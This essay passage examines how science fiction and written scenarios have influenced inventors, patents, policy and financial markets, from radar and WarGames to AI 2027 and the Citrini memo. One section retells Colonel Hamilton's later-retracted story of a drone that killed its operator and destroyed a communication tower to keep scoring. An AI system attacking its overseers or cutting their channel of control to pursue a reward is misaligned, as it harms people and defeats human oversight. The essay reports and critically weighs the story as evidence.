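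Patents are public, so anyone can search them for the influence of fiction. The easiest method, comparing the dates of stories and patents, is also the least informative. Gernsback's favourite example was radar. In a story first published in 1911, his hero tracks a Martian's spacecraft by bouncing waves off it. Robert Watson-Watt, who patented early radar technology in Britain, didn't know the story and was astonished when somebody showed it to him. Several years before Gernsback wrote it, the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had patented a device that used reflected waves to detect ships and trains.

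Formal citations are rarer and can also mislead. Patent examiners cite earlier publications to show that an invention isn't new. An examiner first rejected Charles Hall's patent application for a waterbed because Robert Heinlein had described a hydraulic bed in *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Hall got the patent only after adding technical detail. The rejection shows that the examiner knew of Heinlein's bed, but not that Hall did.

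References that applicants include voluntarily are more useful. A General Electric patent for a space simulator praises the plausible science in Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon*. Dozens of patents on robots and AI discuss Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and more than 3,000 patent documents mention *Star Trek*. But a Google patent on web search mentions Asimov and *The Robots of Dawn* only as sample data. And because lawyers write most patents, some references are probably there to make dull prose livelier.

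Other features of the patent system hide fiction's influence. Applicants must disclose earlier work that could make their invention unpatentable, but not what inspired them. Nobody has to cite a story if a technical article contains the same information. Most stories lack the working detail that examiners look for, and examiners, who spend an estimated 18 hours on each application, can search technical papers much more easily than novels.

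A patent that doesn't mention fiction therefore tells us very little about whether fiction influenced the inventor. Suppose that 5% of inventors who owe something to a story mention science fiction in their patents, and that 1% of other inventors do so for decoration. A mention then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of influence, while the absence of a mention has a ratio of 0.96, which is close to no evidence. So the rarity of these references doesn't refute Gernsback's claim that stories regularly teach inventors how to make things, but little else in the patents supports it.

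### After an episode of *Black Mirror*

A television episode has an exact release date, so researchers can compare what happened before and after it. Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues did this with *Black Mirror* in *Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development* (2024). They reasoned that companies could use viewers' reactions on Twitter to judge whether people might want a technology that didn't exist yet. After an episode first aired, Twitter activity about its technology changed significantly in most cases, but the average number of related patents filed per day changed significantly in only some of them.

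The Twitter result is unsurprising, but the patent result is hard to interpret. *Black Mirror*'s writers may choose technologies that are already attracting attention, in which case patents might have increased without the episode. Companies also need time to develop something they can patent, so a rise soon after broadcast would probably come from work already under way. If researchers test many technologies at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty will appear to change by chance. Patents on similar technologies that no episode featured would make a useful comparison.

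### Science fiction and creativity

Science fiction might also make people more inventive in general, without giving them any particular idea. Marozzo, Crupi and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of watching science fiction on the creativity of individuals*, tested this with 204 university students. Some watched the first episode of *The Expanse*, about a conspiracy in a colonized solar system. Others watched *The Rig*, about workers trapped on an oil platform. Everyone then listed ideas for improving waste management in their city, and three judges scored the ideas from 1 to 7 for originality, number, variety and detail. These are the average scores:

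| | *The Expanse* | *The Rig* |
|---|---|---|
| Students of science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 3.60 | 2.34 |
| Other students | 2.37 | 3.02 |

Marozzo and colleagues found that science fiction made no significant difference to students' creativity overall. They conclude that it makes science students more creative and other students less creative, and they suggest that companies use it to train technical staff.

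That advice goes well beyond the evidence. With one episode of each kind, nobody can tell whether the genre or the particular programme made the difference. The students also rated *The Rig* 3.5 out of 7 for how much it was based on science fiction, so the comparison between genres was hardly clean.

The size of the groups is a more serious problem. The figures that Marozzo and colleagues report as standard deviations fit their other results only if they are standard errors, which show how precisely an average is known. On that reading, the 3.60 comes from about five students, while each of the other three averages comes from roughly 45 to 85. If chance had decided what each student watched, far more than five of the 75 or so science students should have seen *The Expanse*. Students watched in groups of 10 to 20, so whole classes may have watched together. The exclusions also don't add up,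 since removing the 34 students reported as excluded from the original 248 leaves 214. A result that depends on about five students is too weak to support a training programme.

### What founders and inventors say

Nigel Shadbolt, a British computer scientist, told Thought Economics that his interest came from "a combination of Star Trek, far too much Asimov" and the question of whether computers could help us understand ourselves. His account is plausible, and he is the best source on his own enthusiasm. But he explains only why he entered the field, without identifying anything he made differently as a result.

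According to Nautilus, Bill Gates's favourite book is *Stranger in a Strange Land*, Sergey Brin's is Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, and Jeff Bezos's is Banks's Culture series, about a utopia that powerful AIs help to run. Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after Banks's starships. The names came from the novels, but SpaceX would have needed somewhere to land its rockets anyway.

In May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that talked more naturally, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film about a talking AI assistant. The post is first-hand evidence that he noticed the resemblance or wanted customers to notice it. But he wrote it after the product was built, so it doesn't show that the film guided the design. OpenAI could also have decided to build a talking assistant without the film, since speech is an obvious next step after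 text. A design document from a year earlier showing that OpenAI chose one kind of voice over another because of the film would be much better evidence.

People also adjust their memories to fit a good story. According to a popular legend, Martin Cooper invented the mobile phone after watching Captain Kirk use a communicator in *Star Trek*. In a 2015 interview, Cooper said this was exaggerated and that his inspiration was the wrist communicator worn by the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy. He admitted that he had gone along with the *Star Trek* story without believing it. His correction still credits a fictional device, but it is more credible than the legend because he had little to gain from it.

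Documents written at the time are less vulnerable to this. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) compares about 37,000 documents from the archive of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, with some 450 books from his library. Wiscomb argues that reading and translating literature, including Greek and Roman tragedy, profoundly shaped Simon's scientific work, and that a model of the individual from his first book reappears in his early AI program, the Logic Theorist. An archive can establish what Simon read and when, but whether tragedy shaped the program is a matter of interpretation, since he also trained as a political scientist and either kind of reading might have led him to the same idea.

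### Influence or a shared cause

When a story resembles a later invention, the author and the inventor may have followed the same science. Stories can also draw on laboratory work, as *Threshold* did with Robert Jarvik's artificial heart. Minsky advised the makers of *2001*, so if HAL resembles later AI research, that may be because the filmmakers drew on researchers' ideas.

A historian can start by checking whether the inventor knew the story, which rules out Gernsback's influence on Watson-Watt. After that, the most informative similarities are arbitrary ones that the science doesn't require. Mapmakers have used the same principle to catch copyists by adding a street that doesn't exist, which nobody would draw from a proper survey. The word "Metaverse", which Stephenson coined in *Snow Crash* in 1992, is an arbitrary similarity of this kind. A patent application that New York University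 filed in 1997 uses it for a virtual world, and the term almost certainly came from the novel, even if it reached the inventors through other people.

In his autobiography, the submarine engineer Simon Lake called Jules Verne the "director-general of my life" and described how he found fault with the *Nautilus* in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* and tried to improve on it. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the similarity between the two submarines' tanks. Lake's 1900 patent has tanks that fill with water to sink the vessel and empty to raise it, like those of the *Nautilus*. But a submarine needs some way of becoming heavier, so Lake would probably have used tanks even if he had never read Verne.

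Fiction can strongly influence an inventor even when it has little influence on the design. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, was at least indirectly inspired by Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon*, in which a giant cannon fires people into space. Verne's method wouldn't have worked, but the novel supplied a goal. Goddard's rockets in effect turned the cannon around, so that a long, controlled explosion pushed it upwards.

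The clearest case of fiction influencing an idea in computing is a modest one. In 2008 Elmqvist and colleagues presented a way of folding a large space on a screen so that a user can look at several distant parts of it together. They wrote that the technique was inspired by Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where starships travel by "folding space". The case is clear because they named a specific source for a specific idea when they published it, and there was no legend about the idea's origin that could have shaped their account.

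Even in that case, someone else might have found the same technique without Herbert. Robert Fulton tested a submarine called the *Nautilus* in 1800, decades before Verne wrote about his fictional *Nautilus*, so engineers would have kept trying without Verne. A novel can therefore determine who builds a machine, or lead to it being built some years earlier, without being the reason it exists.

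## How stories have affected policy and markets

Governments and stock markets keep better records than inventors do, including dated directives, vote counts and price logs. These records help establish what happened after a story reached officials or traders. It is still hard to find out why, because they deal with many other things in the same week.

### Killer robots at the United Nations

Carpenter interviewed leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its main events to find out how science fiction had affected it. She found that shared film references sometimes made it easier for people on opposite sides to talk to each other, but that the films also hindered the campaign.

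Science fiction stories hurt the campaign against "killer robots" most at the start. *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter's article for Good Authority, describes how worried scientists formed a committee in 2009 and asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups refused because they feared being dismissed as science fiction or accused of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. The campaign did not launch until April 2013, and campaigners chose the name "killer robots" partly to get the comparison out of the way early. Marc Garlasco, a veteran campaigner, said they had learned to turn an insult into armour from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*.

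In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva. Newspapers illustrated their reports with stills from *RoboCop* and *The Terminator*. Inside the hall, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention either film, but supporters of the weapons did so to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

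The campaigners were somewhat less restrained than this suggests. Carpenter's later article cites two 2014 pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Both appeared on campaigners' own websites, so no newspaper editor chose the headlines. Advocates later made their own fictional video about "slaughterbots", small drones that use facial recognition to find and kill people. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, quotes an interview in which one of the people behind the video argues that planes could drop millions of these drones cheaply.

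The evidence that fiction delayed the campaign is fairly good. The disarmament groups had little reason to invent an unflattering explanation, and their earliest statement on the weapons included a defensive line about people who might dismiss them as science fiction. There is much less evidence that fiction influenced governments. Young and Carpenter's survey found that neither the films nor the label significantly changed public opinion overall.

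On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft the text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. During that time diplomats heard many legal arguments and watched armies use drones in real wars, so the agreement provides almost no evidence that a film or video persuaded them.

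### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend it opened. Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwar. A few days later, Reagan told a meeting of advisers and members of Congress about the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of the government's computers.

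*WarGames* is the strongest case of a film influencing policy on computers, because Kaplan traces each step from the film to Reagan's directive. The case of Biden and *Dead Reckoning* is much weaker, since the only link is an aide's remark about the president's mood. Reagan also used the film well, because he took a question from it, as Dai recommends, and got the answer from somebody who could check.

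The screenwriters helped make the film realistic by consulting Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. Through the film, his warning reached a president who hadn't heard it through official channels. Other events might soon have alerted Reagan to the problem. In the summer of 1983, a group of young people from Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Congress held hearings on computer crime that autumn. Reagan's directive probably came earlier because of the film, but the government is unlikely to have ignored the problem for many more years without it.

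*WarGames* also had little effect on what the policy contained. The directive gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian computers, and nothing in the film's plot bears on which agency should do that work. Many in Congress disliked the NSA's role, and in 1987 Congress passed a law giving much of the work to a civilian agency.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

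In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for a resolution asking the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. It also cites Asimov's Three Laws, and suggests that they should apply to the people who design, make and operate robots because the laws cannot be turned into computer code.

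The resolution's best-known proposal was that the Commission should consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then be responsible for damage they caused. The monsters in the opening lines are not enough to show that fiction inspired this idea. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the proposal, partly because they thought science fiction had distorted people's view of robots.

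But lawyers had other reasons to consider the idea. If a machine learns after it leaves the factory, it can be hard to tell who is at fault for an accident. Companies are already legal persons, and the American law professor Lawrence Solum had explored legal personhood for AI in a 1992 article. Politicians who had never read *Frankenstein* could have arrived at the same proposal. The references, like a patent's mention of *Star Trek*, show what the drafters had in mind when they wrote the introduction, but they are weak evidence of where the legal idea came from.

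The proposal didn't become law either. The Commission didn't take it up, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Anyone who read only the 2017 text would overestimate fiction's influence on European law.

### A vice president reads a scenario

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance, a week after interviewing Daniel Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

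That interview is good evidence that the scenario reached Vice President Vance within about six weeks of publication, which few research papers do, but poor evidence that it changed his mind. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he had told an international summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. He would probably have given the same answer about China whether or not he had read the scenario, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race".

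Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that readers would see the danger in such a race. But in their story, China also steals American AI and narrows the gap, which a reader already worried about China could take as a reason to hurry. Readers could react this way however accurate *AI 2027* is on other matters.

To show that *AI 2027* influenced Vance, a researcher would need to find something he did that he would have been unlikely to do without reading it. Briefing papers or notes from his staff might show this when archives open. Until then, the claim that *AI 2027* has shaped American policy rests on evidence that officials read it.

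### The drone that killed its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a drone that earned points for destroying enemy missile sites. A human operator decided whether it could attack. In the story, the drone killed the operator because the operator's orders not to attack kept it from scoring. Hamilton said that after trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

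The society published a summary, and by the start of June news outlets around the world were reporting that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulated test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to know the outcome was plausible.

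The correction greatly weakens the evidence. If the test had taken place, it would have shown that at least one system with this kind of reward attacks the person who gets in its way. But a colonel who has heard the argument might well repeat it whether or not any real drone would behave this way.

The argument still has some value because readers can check its reasoning, which is that a machine rewarded only for destroying targets has no reason to value an order to stop. Unlike the people who brought up *The Terminator* with Yudkowsky, the public could not have known that Hamilton's story was invented, because he told it in the past tense and referred to the trainers as "we".

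### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo written with the investor Alap Shah. The memo is easy to recognize as fiction. The real date at the top is crossed out, with "June 30th, 2028" beside it. The preface, which OODA Loop reproduces in a piece of the same title, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction".

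In the memo, Citrini (2026) looks back on two years of disaster. Unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. The chain of events goes roughly like this:

1. AI tools get good enough at programming that companies can build their own versions of the software they rent, or threaten to, so software firms have to cut their prices.
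2. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. Software firms that charge per user lose more revenue each time a customer lays people off.
3. AI agents start shopping on people's behalf. They have no favourite apps, so delivery services such as DoorDash lose their habitual customers, and the agents avoid the fees that card companies such as Mastercard charge.
4. Former office workers spend less, which puts more companies under pressure to cut costs.
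5. Software firms default on loans that assumed their revenue would keep coming. Some of the lenders had used life insurance customers' savings. By June 2028, people are asking whether borrowers with excellent credit can keep up their mortgages.

Citrini uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary households. The memo uses the techniques of design fiction. It names real companies, attributes invented headlines to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, and gives an invented remark to Kevin Warsh as chair of the Federal Reserve. Because investors read notes in this format every day, they can more easily imagine that the events happened.

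On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 822 points, or 1.7%. Software shares fell 3.8%. Edwards (2026), in *With his tariff plan in tatters*, blamed the panic on trade policy and the memo, "one real and one fictitious". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

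### What else happened that Monday

Many traders blamed the memo. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* relays a CNBC report that people on trading floors cited the memo to explain falls in software and financial shares. At lunchtime that day, Sosnick (2026), of Interactive Brokers, also passed on the view that it was the immediate cause. But investors had plenty of other bad news. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press report on the day's trading, covers falls in the shares of companies threatened by AI without mentioning the memo.

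These are some of the day's falls, with the explanations that reporters and analysts gave. Several come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

| | Fall | Explanations offered |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | President Trump raised his new tariffs to 15% after the Supreme Court struck down the old ones |
| IBM | 13% | Anthropic's Claude could modernize programs in COBOL, an old language; also the memo |
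| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | A new Anthropic tool finds security flaws in code |
| KKR | 8.9% | Its stakes in software companies, and another fund manager's limits on withdrawals |
| American Express | 7.2% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners; also the memo |
| Mastercard | nearly 6% | The memo |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snowstorms |

The same fall in share price can easily be counted as evidence for two different causes, as IBM's was. Edwards included it in the software losses that he attributed largely to the memo, while *Stock Market Update* attributed it to Claude and COBOL. Even if the new product caused all of IBM's fall, the card companies' losses that day would still need an explanation.

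Investors were already selling shares in companies that AI might harm before the memo came out. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) describes one day of such selling, 12 February, when the S&P 500 fell 1.6%. The index fell less than that on the day after the memo's publication, so its fall that day is almost useless as evidence of the memo's influence.

The fall in card companies' shares is more informative about the memo's effect. Neither tariffs nor a tool for old programming languages is an obvious reason to sell Mastercard, but the memo describes how AI agents would avoid its fees. Suppose such a large fall was 60% likely if the memo influenced traders and 15% likely if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 4, which would raise a 40% probability that the memo had a noticeable effect to about 73%.

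The timing also fits the memo as a cause, though less well. Sosnick noted that shares opened roughly flat and rose briefly before they fell. Investors had known about the 15% tariff since Saturday, while the memo was still spreading on Monday morning. But the memo had been public since Sunday, and investors can also change their minds about tariffs.

Researchers could better estimate the memo's effect by comparing minute-by-minute share prices of companies it names, such as DoorDash and Mastercard, with those of similar companies it doesn't name. If shares in the named companies fell no faster than shares in the others as the memo spread, the memo probably had a much smaller effect than people attributed to it.

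### How a text without news could move prices

Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, calls the memo "a basically literary endeavor" that contained no new facts. In a simple model of markets, prices already reflect what investors know, so such a text shouldn't move them. But it can if investors had overlooked a consequence of what they knew, such as what happens to a card company when a machine chooses how to pay. A trader might also sell without believing the memo, because she expects others to sell. The *Financial Times* comment that Edwards quotes allows for this when it describes a point where blog posts move the market, "or at least where people think that they do".

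Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as a news broadcast. He says thousands of Americans panicked, partly because depression and the threat of war had already made them anxious. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that there was hardly any panic, and that newspapers exaggerated it, partly because radio was taking their advertising. If they are right, the most famous example of fiction causing a panic is largely false. The Citrini case calls for similar caution, because a blog post crashing the market makes a better headline than investors already being nervous.

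There is stronger evidence that the memo changed what people talked about. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports that technologists and economists had been discussing these questions for some time, and that the questions were now getting attention as near-term risks. Within two days, Shah had used that attention to argue for a policy, although the memo was "not a prediction". In Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), he calls for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, and sketches a future in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers.

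### The rebuttals

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by Frank Flight that week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, sets out its main points:

- **Jobs.** Advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier, and surveys showed that daily use of generative AI at work was fairly stable.
- **Speed.** New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A machine that can improve itself doesn't make companies adopt it at the same speed.
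- **Cost.** Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power, which would push up its price. Once a machine costs more than a person for some task, companies will keep the person.
- **Demand.** Cheaper production lowers prices, so people can buy more. For total spending to collapse, wages would have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to spend none of their profits.

The job figures are the weakest of these. They count against the memo's claim that layoffs began in early 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2028. The point about cost is better, because the memo describes a spiral "with no natural brake" and a rising price of computing power would act as a brake. The point about demand is the most important, but it could be only partly right. Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky replied by pointing to the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialization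 when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Something like that could make life much worse for workers without the crash that Citrini describes.

Krugman also rejects the memo's economics. He can't think of a case where technology destroyed an industry and caused a general economic crisis, because other people's gains keep up total spending. He allows one exception, where the losers carry so much debt that they have to cut back far more than the winners spend, but he sees no evidence for it. The second half of the memo tries to supply that evidence with its software loans and $13 trillion of mortgages, so the dispute comes down to how much debt the office workers and companies it describes have, which economists can look up.

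Lichtenberg's article also shows how quickly a scenario can come to be treated as a forecast. It calls the memo "a highly speculative piece of financial fiction", then describes what Citrini "predicts" and is "forecasting". Citadel similarly mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty" from a post on Substack, though Citrini had claimed no certainty. Showing that a scenario isn't certain doesn't refute it. A critic can fairly respond that a scenario has to be reasonably likely to be worth a trader's time, and that Shah's call for a tax made more sense if he thought this one was.

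### Is general AI itself a fiction?

Some scholars would say that the Citrini memo stood out only because it admitted to being fiction. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that the expectation of AGI is a "sociotechnical fiction", something that people in science and technology have imagined but that others don't recognize as imaginary because it comes with scientific authority. He builds on the sociologist Jens Beckert's idea that investors facing an uncertain future rely on "fictional expectations". Belsunces Gonçalves thinks such fictions are easier to produce than facts and help bring technologies into being by attracting money and effort.

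Belsunces Gonçalves calls the result deep hype. Ordinary hype is short-lived because a product arrives and people can see whether it works. Deep hype promises to transform civilization at some vague future time, so nobody can show that it has failed, and investment can continue. He contrasts broad technologies with a narrowly defined one such as insulin, whose developers would struggle to recover from a failure. He also thinks deep hype helps technology companies present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the proper guardians of the future.

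His evidence is a set of statements by prominent people in the field. The statements show that leaders make grand promises, and large investments did follow, but they can't show how much of the investment the promises caused. Investors might also have been responding to products and revenue, which have grown faster than most forecasters expected. A researcher could separate the two by checking whether companies that talk more about AGI raise more money than companies with similar sales that talk about it less.

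His argument also works better against vague promises than against specific forecasts. A chief executive who promises abundance "one day" can't be proved wrong, whereas *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, and its authors have graded some of them in public. If investors put money into AI because of a forecast like that, they are relying on an expectation that can fail, as anyone who buys shares does.

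Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, focus more on law. They compare three texts: an account of AI's dangers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"; and a statement of philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalized people. They argue that stories like these make AI's path seem predetermined, so governments consider fewer options. Those who fear extinction push for central control, enthusiasts oppose regulation, and some critics see reform as futile.

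The comparison brings out each group's assumptions well. For example, Andreessen associates his opponents with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, the same tactic Carpenter saw supporters of autonomous weapons use in Geneva. But comparing three texts can't show that they led any government to consider fewer options. Two of the three also fit the argument badly. MIRI wants an international "off switch" and DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, and neither request would make sense if the group making it thought the path of AI was fixed.

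In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026), who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, makes a similar complaint about inevitability from within science fiction. He notes that AI companies describe their technology as extremely dangerous and insist that they must be the ones to build it quickly. He thinks AI's seemingly unstoppable advance is the result of human choices. He is right that companies and governments could choose otherwise, but that doesn't settle how capable the machines will be if they don't.

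### Making assumptions easier to attack

Defenders of scenarios can accept much of this. If people will act on imagined futures anyway, it is better to write those futures down in enough detail for others to find the weak step. For example, within four days of the Citrini memo's publication, Citadel had identified its assumption about how the owners of AI spend their profits, and Krugman had asked who was in debt. In an online discussion with the same title as the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a reader asked why the central bank couldn't solve the problem by creating money and handing it out. A speech about AI transforming the economy would have given these critics much less detail to examine.

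However, that kind of criticism takes time, and investors can trade before it appears. Citrini published on Sunday, investors sold on Monday, and Lichtenberg reported Citadel's reply on Thursday. Anyone who sold Mastercard on Monday because of the memo did so before most of the arguments against it had appeared. A government writing a law over two years has time to consider the replies, as long as somebody shows them to officials along with the story.

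Citrini could have shortened the delay by listing the memo's main assumptions at the top, so that traders could start debating them on Sunday night. Those assumptions were that computing power stays cheap, the winners don't spend their gains, office workers carry too much debt, and the central bank can't help.
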